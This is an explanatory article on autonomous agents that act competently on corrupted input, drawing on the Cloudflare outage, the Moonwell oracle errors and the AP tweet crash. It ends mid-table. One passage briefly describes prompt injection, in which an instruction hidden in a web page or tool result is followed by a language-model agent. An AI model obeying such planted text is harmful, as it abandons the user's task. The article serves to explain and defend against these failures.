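# Corrupted input data as a cause of failure in competent autonomous agents

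## What it means for a competent agent to fail on bad input

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it without a person approving each step. Autopilots, trading programs, and language models that search databases and run code are all agents in this sense. Such a system can do harm by deciding badly, but it can also do harm by deciding well based on false information, such as a reading from a failed sensor, an hour-old price treated as current, or one customer's balance filed under another customer's name.

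Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, define an agent as something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. For software, the "sensors" may be only keystrokes, files and network packets. They describe the agent's behaviour as a function that takes everything the agent has perceived so far and returns an action. This function is also commonly called the policy, written π. An upstream input is any information the agent receives from a source it does not control, such as a sensor, a price feed, a database or another program.

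A heating controller in an empty holiday house, for example, fetches the night's forecast low from a weather service every evening and runs the boiler if the low is below 3 °C, so that the pipes don't freeze. This is a good policy. One winter the service switches to Fahrenheit without notice. On a night when the temperature will fall to −5 °C, the service sends 23. The controller treats this as 23 °C and leaves the boiler off, and a pipe bursts.

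The true input (−5) is o, and the input that arrived (23) is õ. The controller's action was π(õ), when the right one was π(o). *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) uses the same symbols in its tests of language-model agents that analyse data, where o is what a tool returned and õ is the altered version that reaches the agent.

### The clean-data test

The notation gives a measure of how much harm the wrong value did:

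loss due to the input = loss(π(õ)) − loss(π(o))

Loss here means the cost given the true state of the world. The house is equally cold in both terms, and only the number that reaches the controller differs. Suppose a burst pipe costs £3,000 and a night's gas costs £4. The loss due to the input is then £2,996, because the policy would have cost £4 even with a correct reading.

By this measure, a failure is due to the input only if the same agent would have acted well on clean data, so that loss(π(o)) is low, and the corrupted data led to a much worse result, so that the difference is large. If the programmer had typed the comparison backwards, so that the boiler ran only on warm nights, the pipe would have burst with the true figure of −5 and survived with the false 23. The loss due to the input would then be negative, and the fault would lie in the policy. A wrong value may also have no effect.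 If the service sends −2 instead of −5, the boiler runs either way.

Real agents complicate the test because most of them act many times. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *RITE*, a benchmark for e-commerce agents, where each result joins the agent's history and every later action depends on that history. The two losses therefore have to cover the whole run, since one wrong value can affect a dozen later decisions. Language-model agents are also partly random. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on multi-step tasks and found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Comparing a single bad run with a single good one therefore proves little, and the losses need to be averaged over repeated runs.

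Experimenters know the uncorrupted input, o, because they plant the corruption themselves and can run the agent with and without it, while accident investigators have to reconstruct it afterwards from recordings. Some studies use a looser baseline. The "override rate" in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) is the share of questions an agent first answered correctly with no tool on which a corrupted tool result then changed its answer. This compares bad input with no input, rather than with good input.

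### Forms of corruption, silent and explicit

A corrupted input misstates what it reports, whether by accident or by design. It does so in a handful of recurring ways:

- Missing. BiGG Models, a biological database, returns an empty organism field for one of its entries to programs that query it, although the organism appears elsewhere on the same site. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, found this in an audit of scientific tools.
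- Stale. A cache, which stores earlier results to save time, returns yesterday's price in today's format.
- Wrong unit or scale. The weather service sends Fahrenheit to a controller that expects Celsius.
- Duplicated. A payment record arrives twice, and the day's takings come out too high.
- Truncated. A database sends the first 1,000 of 10,000 matching records and the agent presents them as "the records", an example from Singh and colleagues.
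- Correct value, wrong label. Store B took $450,000, the highest revenue of any store, and the figure arrives under the name of Store A. This one comes from Tao and Yin.

When a true number has the wrong label, Tao and Yin point out, checking that the amount is positive or reasonable cannot expose the error; the agent needs evidence that ties the amount to the store. An error of this kind probably led to the sudden dive of a Qantas airliner in 2008. According to the Australian accident investigators' report, the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), a unit on board combined one measurement's value with another's label and sent it on as valid.

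Nobody has measured well how common each form is. Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 failures across 15 biological tools, and the most frequent type was missing data or fields, with 38 occurrences. But they looked for failures that the tools' documentation and code had led them to suspect, so the counts reflect what they searched for as much as how the tools fail.

Any of these corruptions can reach the agent with or without a warning. An explicit error comes with one, as when a request times out or a service rejects a renamed parameter. Zhang and colleagues give the most exact definition of a silent error, as a returned result that differs from the correct one in a way that matters to the task but is plausible, fits the tool's specified format, and carries no sign of failure. Kraishan created silent faults by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropping an item from a list, or replacing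 a field, while keeping the type and shape of the real result.

Zhang and colleagues also built three versions of the same tool result at the same point in a task: the correct value, a plausible wrong one (a silent error), and an open failure. The agent has reason to try again or look elsewhere after an open failure but not after a silent error, even though the silent error seems to give it more to work with by supplying a value.

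Whether a failure is silent depends on the recipient as well as the data. An agent that reads an empty field as "not recorded" knows that information may be missing, while one that reads it as "none" is misled. Singh and colleagues accordingly define a failure as silent when nothing adequately discloses the limitation to the downstream agent or user. A list of 1,000 records is incomplete but not misleading if it comes with a note that 9,000 more exist, and without that note it is a corrupted input.

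### Neighbouring problems

Several other failures look similar from outside, and the clean-data test sorts out most of them.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses "data poisoning" for attacks at the training stage, in which an adversary inserts or modifies some of the training examples. The damage is then in the agent's policy π itself, so correct input when the agent acts does not repair it. "Poisoning" is not always used this way. Tao and Yin call their set-up "silent tool poisoning", although it leaves training untouched.

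The subject also excludes changed conditions that the agent's inputs reflect accurately. Russell and Norvig describe the female sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to drag the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and will do so dozens of times. Her information about the caterpillar's location is correct, but her plan has no provision for someone moving it. Here õ equals o, so the loss due to the input is zero.

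An agent with accurate input can also fail because its goal is wrong. In another of Russell and Norvig's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner is scored on the amount of dirt it picks up. Even with a flawless dirt sensor, it can maximize its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back onto it and cleaning again.

Prompt injection is harder to separate from corrupted input. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or tool result, and a language-model agent follows it when it reads the text. This failure passes the clean-data test because the agent behaves well once the hidden text is removed. The difference is that an injected instruction changes the agent's task, while a corrupted input changes only the facts on which the agent acts. Tao and Yin make the same distinction, changing the evidence a tool returns without asking the agent to follow any malicious instruction. Corrupted input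 can still be deliberate, so a false price counts whether it came from a software bug or a rival trader.

Taxonomies of AI risk cover such failures, though not prominently. NIST catalogues attacks, including indirect prompt injection as a separate class, but excludes flaws that cause trouble without an adversary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from very capable systems, identifies four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. (Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement of the paper calls mistakes "accidents".) The paper defines a mistake as a harmful output from a system that did not know the output would lead to harm its developer did not intend. In its example, an agent running a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance,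 so it overloads the line and burns it out.

Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misalignment by where the reason for the harm lies. In misalignment the reason is intrinsic, meaning that it lies in the system or its training, as a wrong goal does. In a mistake the reason is extrinsic and lies in the environment, as when a system jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. Examining the model can reveal misalignment, but finding mistakes requires looking at the setting in which the model works. Corrupted input is plainly extrinsic, so the failures it causes are mistakes.

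Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside. They reason that ordinary safety engineering already keeps mistakes from causing severe harm, meaning harm to humanity at large, and that defences against adversaries should catch mistakes too. That may well be right for harm on that scale, but it has little bearing on a burst pipe or a ruined trading firm. Two steps in their argument also fit corrupted input less well than mistakes in general. First, they trace mistakes to a lack of capability or information, and conclude that a major part of the remedy is to make systems more capable. But a more capable agent can still lack a fact it needs, and its capability helps only if it has some way to notice the gap or check the value. Second, they describe mistakes as the case with no adversary, yet when an outsider falsifies a price feed, the resulting failure meets their definition of a mistake.

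### Is an agent that trusts a bad feed competent?

The clean-data test calls an agent competent if it would have acted well on correct input. One may object that this is too generous. A controller that receives a forecast of 23 °C in January, after ten nights of frost, has good reason to doubt it, and a policy that ignores such reasons is a bad policy. Russell and Norvig make the general argument with the example of someone who crosses a busy road without looking. The crossing is irrational even though the person perceived no truck, because the risk of crossing without looking is too great. Looking is itself an action, and a rational agent looks when doing so improves the expected result.

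The same chapter contains the reply. A man sees an old friend across an empty street and steps out to meet him, and a cargo door falls from an airliner at 33,000 feet and crushes him. He was not irrational, because rationality maximises expected performance, and only an omniscient agent could maximise actual performance. The truck and the cargo door differ in how much effort it takes to look and how likely looking is to reveal a danger. A glance down the road takes little effort and trucks are common, whereas falling cargo doors are rare and nobody could cross a street if they had to search the sky first.

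An agent cannot detect some errors from the information it receives. Zhang and colleagues include stale values in their classification of silent errors but leave them out of the benchmark, because recognising one requires earlier or time-stamped evidence that the agent does not see. Checks also depend on further inputs, which may repeat the same error. For example, a second weather service may buy its forecasts from the first.

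Distrusting all input doesn't solve the problem either. A controller that ran the boiler every night of the year would have no loss due to the input, because no forecast could change what it did, but it would burn gas unnecessarily throughout July. Language-model agents can trust tools too much or too little. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents with reliable tool results clearly outperformed the same agents without tool evidence, but persistently misleading results could make them perform worse than having none. In *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), ignoring a correct tool result accounted for at least 15% of errors in mathematical reasoning for every combination of four models and four problem sets.

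So the useful question is which checks are worth their cost. Let p be the chance that an input is corrupted, d the share of corrupted inputs that a check catches, and Δ the loss it then prevents. On the other side, let c be the price of running the check, f the share of correct inputs it wrongly rejects, and K the cost of each such rejection. The check pays for itself when

p · d · Δ > c + (1 − p) · f · K

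If a false forecast that would burst the pipe comes one night in 2,000, the expected loss is about £1.50 a night. A second forecast that costs 10p and catches nearly every such error is worth buying, even if it disagrees for no good reason one night in ten and the boiler runs needlessly, which adds 40p. Paying a caretaker £20 a visit to drive out every evening and read a thermometer would cost more than the loss it prevents.

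On this view, the objection is partly right. "Competent" describes how an agent makes decisions when given correct information, and using the clean-data test to find the cause of a failure does not excuse anyone. If a check costing 10p would have caught the error, the designer who left it out bears some responsibility.

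## How errors enter data pipelines and spread

The forecast that misled the heating controller reached it through a data pipeline, a chain of programs that collect values, reshape them and pass them on. Different teams or companies often own these programs, and an error can enter at any of them.

### From source to action

Suppose the weather service forecasts tonight's low for a district by averaging predictions from ten local stations, and all ten predictions should be −5 °C.

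A value may be wrong at its source because a sensor sticks, someone mistypes a figure, or the owner of a database changes what an existing field means. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) sorts pipeline failures into six recurring classes, one of which, "upstream source changes", includes such changes of meaning as well as moved files and revoked credentials. Computing hardware can also produce false values. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how faulty graphics chips at Microsoft can process requests incorrectly and return gibberish.

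The next step is encoding, in which a program writes down a reading with a type (such as decimal number or text), a field name and perhaps a unit. The switch to Fahrenheit was an encoding fault because the service had the right temperature but wrote it in a form that the controller misread. Mismatched types can be just as hard to notice. In slides from 2019, the practitioner @rmn recalls an incident in which one of several models working together expected a particular data type, and decimal numbers and text were confused. The fault was very hard to track down because the system's performance metrics looked normal.

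Other programs then transform the data by converting units, filtering records, matching one table against another and filling gaps. *From Ad-Hoc Scripts to Orchestrated Pipelines* (2026), an account of a system that measures how well software teams work, calls one fault at this stage the "Phantom Zero". A request for data times out or stops partway, and the next program treats the missing result as a valid empty set, which turns an explicit error into a silent one. The dashboard shows "0 incidents", as it would if there had been no incidents. A weather service with this fault might record 0 °C for every station it failed to reach.

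Aggregation, which combines many values into one, can turn absurd inputs into a plausible result. If one of the ten stations switches to Fahrenheit and sends 23, the average is −2.2 °C and the boiler still runs. If three stations switch, the average is 3.4 °C, just above the controller's threshold of 3 °C, so the boiler stays off and the pipe freezes. A low of 23 °C in January would look suspicious, but 3.4 °C looks like ordinary winter weather.

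The service then sends its figure to every subscriber, and some of them store it for later. An error at this step reaches every boiler on the service, whereas a bad reading at one station affects only one district. It can also reach several models inside one company. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, describes Google's machine-learning platform as a "pipeline of pipelines", in which some pipelines depend on others and may share the same data.

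Finally, a program reads the value and acts on it. Its programmers will have built in assumptions, such as that a field is never blank or that a list never exceeds a certain length. These assumptions differ between programs, so the same corrupted input can crash one and cause another to act wrongly.

Failures usually appear several steps after their cause, as *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* points out. In the heating example, a plumber is the first person to see evidence of the fault. To trace a failure back to its cause, engineers need lineage records, which show what data each program used and where that data came from.

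### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network of servers between websites and their visitors, passing on ordinary traffic and filtering out attacks. On 18 November 2025, an error in one of its own data files stopped much of that traffic. Cloudflare (2025) published an account the same day that is detailed enough to trace the error step by step.

The file belonged to Cloudflare's Bot Management product, which uses a machine-learning model to give every request a bot score, an estimate of whether a person or a program sent it. Low scores mean "probably a bot", so a website owner might write a rule that blocks every request scoring below 30. The model bases its score on a list of features, which are traits of a request. Every few minutes, Cloudflare generates a new file listing these features and sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new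 kinds of bot.

A query to a ClickHouse database produced the list. The database splits its data across many machines. Users query tables in a section named "default", and those tables draw on underlying ones in a section named "r0". Until that morning, users who asked for a table's columns saw only those in "default". At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing permissions so that users would also see the columns in "r0", which they could already access indirectly.

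The query for the feature file selected the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying a section. This worked while only one section was visible. Now the query also returned the columns from "r0", and the file filled up with duplicates. Each row was accurate, and the result was more complete than before, but the program that built the file treated each row as a separate feature.

The software that read the file reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features. The model was using about 60, so the limit seemed generous, but the bad file contained more than 200. (Cloudflare says at one point that the file doubled in size. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the number of rows must have grown by more than that, and elsewhere the company does write of "more than doubling".)

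Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. The new proxy detected that the file exceeded the limit, but its code didn't handle that result, so the program crashed and visitors got an error page. The old proxy produced no error pages, but the model failed to produce proper scores and all traffic received a score of zero. As a result, sites with rules to block bots blocked large numbers of real people.

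The old proxy is the clearer example of a competent agent failing on bad input. The new proxy crashed with an explicit error, but on the old one the score was a meaningless zero and no error appeared. A rule that blocks low scores works well when the scores are right, and here it treated the zero like any other low score, as its owner had asked.

The crash on the new proxy was probably worse for most customers than the silent failure on the old one, although it was easier to see. A website that didn't use bot scores in its rules was unaffected on the old proxy but could go down on the new one. At 13:05, during the outage, Cloudflare switched two of its internal services to the old proxy, knowing that it had the fault too but was less affected by it. Nobody could count the silent failure in the usual way, because Cloudflare's chart of the outage shows server errors and the old proxy produced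 none.

### Why the fault looked like an attack

The network repeatedly failed and recovered because of an internal fault. Cloudflare calls this pattern very unusual for an internal error. Such faults usually stay in place until someone repairs them.

The failure was intermittent because engineers were rolling out the permissions change gradually across the database cluster. The query that generated the feature file ran every five minutes on one part of the cluster or another, and the file was bad whenever the query ran on an updated part. With a quarter of the cluster updated, roughly one file in four would have been bad. Each new file went to the entire network, so a good file ended the failure and the next bad one brought it back. The failure became constant only when every machine had the new permissions.

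The engineers suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic, because the pattern fitted and there had been a series of such attacks shortly before. Then, by coincidence, Cloudflare's status page went down as well. That page runs entirely outside the company's own infrastructure, so some of the team thought that someone was attacking both.

The engineers also started their investigation far from the cause. The first symptom they investigated, at 11:32, was trouble in Workers KV, a storage service that depends on the proxy, which depends on the bot module, which depends on the file, which depends on the query. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the trigger and were working to restore an earlier version. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had a correct one in place worldwide by 14:30, three hours after customers first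 saw errors. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

Releasing a change gradually is normally a precaution. Here the database change was released gradually but the file that depended on it was not, so the gradual update protected nobody and made the fault harder to recognise.

Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, writes that a large percentage of the apparent shifts in a machine-learning model's input data come from internal errors, such as bugs in the pipeline, missing values filled in incorrectly, or values scaled with statistics from the wrong subset of the data. Engineers can easily mistake these errors for a change in the world, such as new customer habits or a competitor's price cut. If they then retrain the model to suit the "new" data, they build the error into it.

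### Unity's bad data

Cloudflare could undo the damage by replacing a file, but Unity, which makes software for building video games and sells advertising inside games, recovered more slowly in 2022. On its first-quarter earnings call, Unity told investors that it expected to lose about $110 million that year for two reasons. A fault in its platform had made its advertising tool, Audience Pinpointer, less accurate. Some of its training data had also lost value, partly because Unity had taken in bad data from a large customer.

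Unity did not divide the $110 million between the two causes, although people sometimes quote it as the cost of one customer's bad data. The sum also covered more than direct losses. John Riccitiello, then the chief executive, included the cost of recovering in stages, as Unity rebuilt data, trained and improved its models, and then waited for customers to increase their spending again. He also included the cost of delaying new products while engineers dealt with the problem. The figure was a forecast, and the finance chief expected about 60% of it to fall in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. That leaves nothing for the first quarter, although the trouble had already reduced revenue in February and March.

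Some of the damage also differed in kind from Cloudflare's, because bad training data harms the policy rather than the live input. But the same bad record can cause both problems. If a company feeds incoming data both to a live model and into the next round of training, one error may hurt it twice, first while the bad data keeps arriving and then until it has trained a new model.

### How common such faults are

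*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020), the best-known study of the question, drew on almost 15 years of running some of Google's largest machine-learning pipelines and examined the outages of one of the biggest and oldest. It found that most had little to do with machine learning itself and more to do with the pipeline running on many machines at once. Huyen reports that 60 of the 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning. Many of the 96 were faults in job scheduling or in the data pipeline, such as a program combining data from several sources incorrectly. McGlohon reports that 30% of outages were "inherent to ML" and 40% were inherent to distributed systems. The two accounts don't quite match, since Huyen's count leaves 36 of 96 failures, or about 38%, directly related to machine learning. But they agree that a good model was more likely to fail because of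 the systems around it than because of its own learning.

Chen and colleagues provide newer figures from Microsoft's generative AI services, covering June 2020 to February 2024. They read the records of high-severity incidents and assigned each a main cause:

| Main cause | Share of high-severity incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure (hardware, network, storage) | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
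| Code bugs | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Operators' errors | 12.7% |

In 6.7% of all the incidents, the cause was a code bug in which the software failed to check the format of data that a model needed or to detect that some was missing. In one case, a customer uploaded a malformed training dataset, the upload program accepted it, and the failure appeared only later in another part of the system.

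Chen and colleagues also sorted the incidents by symptom. In 14.5% of them, the service ran without an error but returned a bad result. Most of these were low-quality answers, and the rest were faults in the filters that should block harmful content.

The *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found configuration to be the leading cause of cloud failures, ahead of overload and network trouble, although the reports it analysed for this finding date from 2020. A configuration setting is an upstream input to the program that reads it, so this suggests that bad input of one kind or another is a common cause of outages.

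These studies don't show how often corrupted input causes failures, because none of them has a category for it. Cloudflare's outage could be classified as a configuration error, because the file configured the bot module, as a code bug, because the new proxy should not have crashed, or as an operator error, because operators changed the permissions. Two careful researchers might well choose differently, and the 6.7% in Microsoft's data is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of incidents caused by a wrong value.

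### What the published record leaves out

Most incidents never become public, and those that do are not a fair sample. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) considered nine cloud systems as sources for a public collection of incident reports. They dropped three (CircleCI, Notion and Alibaba Cloud) because most of the reports gave too little detail about causes and repairs, and a fourth, Amazon Web Services, because it had published only 17 reports, though good ones. Even among the remaining five, many reports contained little more than a notice that the problem was over. Of the 950 reports they kept, 429 came from Atlassian. Counts of causes in such a collection therefore partly reflect which companies write informative reports.

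Published cases are also biased against silent errors, so they probably overstate the share of corrupted inputs that end in a crash. A company explains a failure publicly when its customers have noticed it. Customers notice a dead website at once, but they may never notice that a price was an hour old or that an average included the wrong stations. If they don't, there is no incident to report, even inside the company.

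Microsoft's internal records include incidents that were never made public, but they still miss errors that nobody detected. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of its generative AI incidents, against 13.7% for its other cloud services, and users often had to point out invalid results themselves. Part of the gap reflects immaturity, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and their monitors also gave more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). Still, when detection depends so much on people noticing, some errors must go unseen. Murphy and Underwood's *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* cites a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners who responded did not monitor how well their models performed in use.

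### Staged release

The feature file did so much damage because it went everywhere at once, as did the CrowdStrike file that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. Staged release is the standard way to prevent this. An operator sends a new version to a small part of the system first, called a canary, and moves on to a larger part only if no problems appear. If problems do appear, the operator or an automatic process stops the release and restores the last good version.

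Staged release doesn't make a bad file any less likely. It reduces the exposure, which one can measure as the share of the system affected multiplied by the time:

exposure = s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + … + sₖtₖ

Here sᵢ is the share of the system that has the new version at stage i, tᵢ is how long that stage lasts, and k is the stage at which the operator detects the fault and reverses the release. Suppose the stages are 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the network, for five minutes each. A fault caught at the end of the first stage causes the equivalent of 0.05 minutes of total failure, and one caught at the end of the third causes about 3 minutes. Cloudflare did not release its file in stages, and 182 minutes passed between the first customer errors and the repair. The equivalent time of total failure was less than 182 minutes, because the failure was intermittent at first and did not affect every customer,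 but it was still far longer than in either staged example.

According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month after the outage, the company already released new software in stages, first to employees and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans. Configuration changes, including the feature file, skipped these stages and reached the network within seconds. On 5 December 2025, before the company had fixed this, another instant configuration change broke 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In May 2026 the company announced that it had finished the repairs. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes a new system that releases data files in stages, monitors the results and automatically reverses bad changes. Cloudflare says that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.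 This is the company's own assessment, but the design of the new system makes it believable.

The drawback of staging is delay. Cloudflare replaced the feature file every five minutes to respond quickly to new bots. If a release takes twenty minutes, as in the example above, three more files will have appeared before the first has reached everyone, and most of the network will be using old data. An operator has to weigh the harm from stale input against the harm from a bad file. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes were useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

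Staging also fails if the early stages never test the new version. On 12 June 2025 a large part of Google's cloud went down because of a fault in Service Control, a program that checks policies and usage limits. Google had released new code for it region by region without trouble, but the code ran only on a certain kind of policy, and none existed during the release. According to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, someone later added a policy with blank fields, the database copied it to every region within seconds, and the program crashed in all of them. In the fuller text reposted by Ventrata, Google says that a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code gradually, would have exposed the fault in testing.

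People can also bypass the safeguard. Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs traffic to websites and applications, had a protection layer for configuration changes. Microsoft reports that on 9 October 2025 staff cleaned up stuck customer records by hand in a way that bypassed this layer, and incompatible data spread through the system. Twenty days later, a faulty configuration change disrupted the service again, this time for nearly nine hours (InfoQ, 2025).

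A more basic difficulty is that canaries miss silent errors, since they help only when they visibly react. If Cloudflare had released its bad file in stages to the old proxy alone, and watched only for server errors, the file would have passed every stage. The operator would also have needed to watch the bot scores and know that a sudden run of zeros was wrong. The signs are often subtler in machine-learning models, and Murphy and Underwood give two reasons why canaries work less well for them. A model's behaviour depends heavily on what its users do, which changes over time, so the model may have to run for a long while before anyone can judge it. Companies also tend to run several models at once, and these can influence one another, which leaves no stable baseline.

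Some inputs can't be rolled out in stages. A trading program needs the current market price immediately, and the price would be out of date by the time a canary test finished.

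## Automated trading and lending on wrong prices and false news

A wrong price can cause a loss within seconds. On 4 November 2025 a price oracle, a service that supplies prices to programs on a blockchain, valued one wrsETH at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. The token is normally worth about one ether. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*, an attacker exploited the error within 30 seconds by borrowing heavily against the token. The attacker made about $1 million and left Moonwell, the lending platform that relied on the oracle, with almost $3.7 million in unpaid loans.

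Bad input is so costly in markets partly because trading is fast and partly because traders use borrowed money. An investor who puts up $1,000, borrows $4,000 and buys $5,000 of shares loses the whole $1,000 if the shares fall by 20%. Lenders protect themselves by automatically selling a borrower's assets once the value of those assets drops below a fixed threshold. A price that is 1% too low may therefore have no effect, while one that is 10% too low forces a sale. The sale is hard to undo, because transfers on most blockchains are final and stock exchanges cancel trades only under narrow rules.

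Many programs also read the same prices and news. If they all sell a company's shares because of the same false report, their sales push the real share price down, and programs that never received the report may then sell because the price has fallen.

### The false Associated Press tweet

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell at once and recovered within minutes, as the news agency and the White House denied the report. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, put the fall at $136 billion and blame automated systems that acted on a single unverified headline.

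That figure is the drop in the total value of the shares, most of which nobody sold. People who sold near the bottom lost money even though prices later recovered, and those who bought from them gained.

It is also uncertain how much of the selling came from programs that interpret news. Programs that follow only prices could have started selling once the fall began, and some sellers were surely people.

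The account was genuine, so a program that checked the sender would have found nothing wrong. A program that waited for a second news agency to confirm the explosions would not have sold, but it would react late to every true report.

### Moonwell's one-dollar token

Moonwell lends through programs on a blockchain, with no staff approving loans. Borrowers deposit tokens as collateral. If the collateral becomes worth too little compared with the loan, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral worth about as much as the repayment, plus a small bonus. This is called liquidation, and bots do most of it because the bonus goes to whoever acts first.

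One token that Moonwell accepts is cbETH, which represents ether on deposit and the rewards it has earned. In February 2026 one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. To find its price in dollars, a program has to multiply two numbers:

1.12 ether per cbETH × about $1,960 per ether ≈ $2,200 per cbETH

A change to Moonwell's settings that took effect on 15 February left out the second number. As a result, the oracle reported a price of about $1.12, according to the company's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. The ratio of 1.12 was correct, but Moonwell's programs treated it as a price in dollars, much as the heating controller treated Fahrenheit as Celsius.

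Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $12,000. Moonwell's programs now valued the collateral at $11.20, so a bot could repay about $11 of the loan and take all ten tokens. The borrower lost the tokens but still had the $12,000. The rest of the loan became bad debt because the borrower had no collateral left to lose by not repaying it.

Bots took 1,096 cbETH in this way. Meanwhile, a smaller group of users deposited small amounts of other tokens and borrowed large amounts of cbETH at the falsely low price. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous but detailed account, breaks down the $1.78 million of bad debt by the token owed. About $1.03 million was owed in cbETH, which suggests that these users caused more of the bad debt than the liquidations did.

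Anthias Labs, which manages risk for Moonwell, detected the error within four minutes and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost zero. This stopped new borrowing but not the liquidations. Correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days and, according to the post-mortem, "could not be bypassed". Such delays normally give users time to spot a bad change before it takes effect. Here the bad change had already passed, with 99.1% of the vote, so the delay held up the correction instead.

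Moonwell did not reverse the liquidations. Its team proposed to compensate about 181 borrowers for net losses that it estimated at $2.68 million (MEXC reposted the details). The Cryptonomist (2026) reported that the money would come from Moonwell's treasury and future fees, subject to a vote. The $2.68 million partly overlaps with the $1.78 million of bad debt, so adding them would count some of the money twice. The team calculated losses as the full value of the seized tokens minus the debt that liquidators repaid. By that method, the borrower in the example would have lost nearly $22,000, even though they kept the $12,000 loan.

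People disagree about how much AI contributed to the error. The code change listed Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, as a co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the loss to faulty code that the model co-wrote. However, an AI wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organization's official view.

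Rekt also blames the AI, but its list of the model's contributions does not include the price formula. The model tidied the code, improved its error handling, and added a test that the price was greater than zero, which $1.12 passes. This supports the narrower claim that the model worked on the change without noticing the fault. The human reviewers and GitHub's Copilot, an AI tool that reviewed the code, also missed it.

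According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first blamed the model later conceded that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, and criticised the lack of rigorous testing. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy also noted that no test checked whether the price was sensible. The missing test is the better explanation, since a comparison with the market price would have exposed the error whoever wrote the code.

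### The price-band fault of 3 June 2024

US stock exchanges have a safeguard called Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a band around each stock's recent average price. Trades cannot take place outside the band, and if the price stays at the band's edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. For stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the Consolidated Tape Association publishes the bands, along with a combined feed of prices from all the exchanges.

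Some of the bands were wrong between 9:30 and 10:27 on the morning of 3 June 2024, according to a statement from the association that The Stack reproduced. The association said that a new software release may have caused the problem, and it recovered by switching to a second data centre that still ran the old version. Meanwhile, the exchange's programs read the false bands and halted trading in up to 40 stocks, according to the NYSE statement in Fox Business' *NYSE technical trading glitch hits Berkshire Hathaway, others*.

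One of those stocks was the Class A share of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company. At about 9:50 its price fell from around $622,000 to $185 within seconds, according to a letter from the brokerage Interactive Brokers (2024) to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The false bands may not fully explain those trades. In an objection reprinted by Markets Media, the trader Joe Saluzzi pointed out that a sale at such a price should first have used up all the higher offers to buy.

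That evening the NYSE cancelled every Berkshire trade at or below $603,718.30 (Fortune, 2024), so anyone who had sold a share for $185 got it back.

While trading was halted, clients of Interactive Brokers saw the $185 price and sent market orders, which buy at whatever price is available. Trading resumed at $648,000, and the price climbed to nearly $742,000 within 98 seconds, according to the company's notice in Markets Media (2024). The NYSE refused to cancel these overpriced purchases or pay compensation. Interactive Brokers reimbursed its clients at a loss of $48 million, The Wealth Advisor (2024) reported.

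In its letter, Interactive Brokers complained that the rules do not let exchanges review a trade as clearly erroneous if its price was inside the published band. An error in the bands can therefore allow a trade at a wrong price and also prevent the exchange from undoing it.

The exchange's halting programs pass the clean-data test, because they would not have halted most of the 40 stocks if the bands had been right. The $48 million loss is a less direct example, because people mistook a false price for a bargain and the brokerage's systems passed on their orders as instructed.

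### False data inside a trading agent

In *TradeTrap* (2025), Yan, Mei and colleagues gave two language-model agents $5,000 each to trade about 100 large US stocks in a replay of one October's prices. The "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, while the "procedural" agent followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. In each run the researchers corrupted only one part of the system. The table shows how much the agents gained or lost over the month.

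| Input | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct data | +7.81% | +0.91% or +0.99% |
| Genuine news added | +11.59% | not run |
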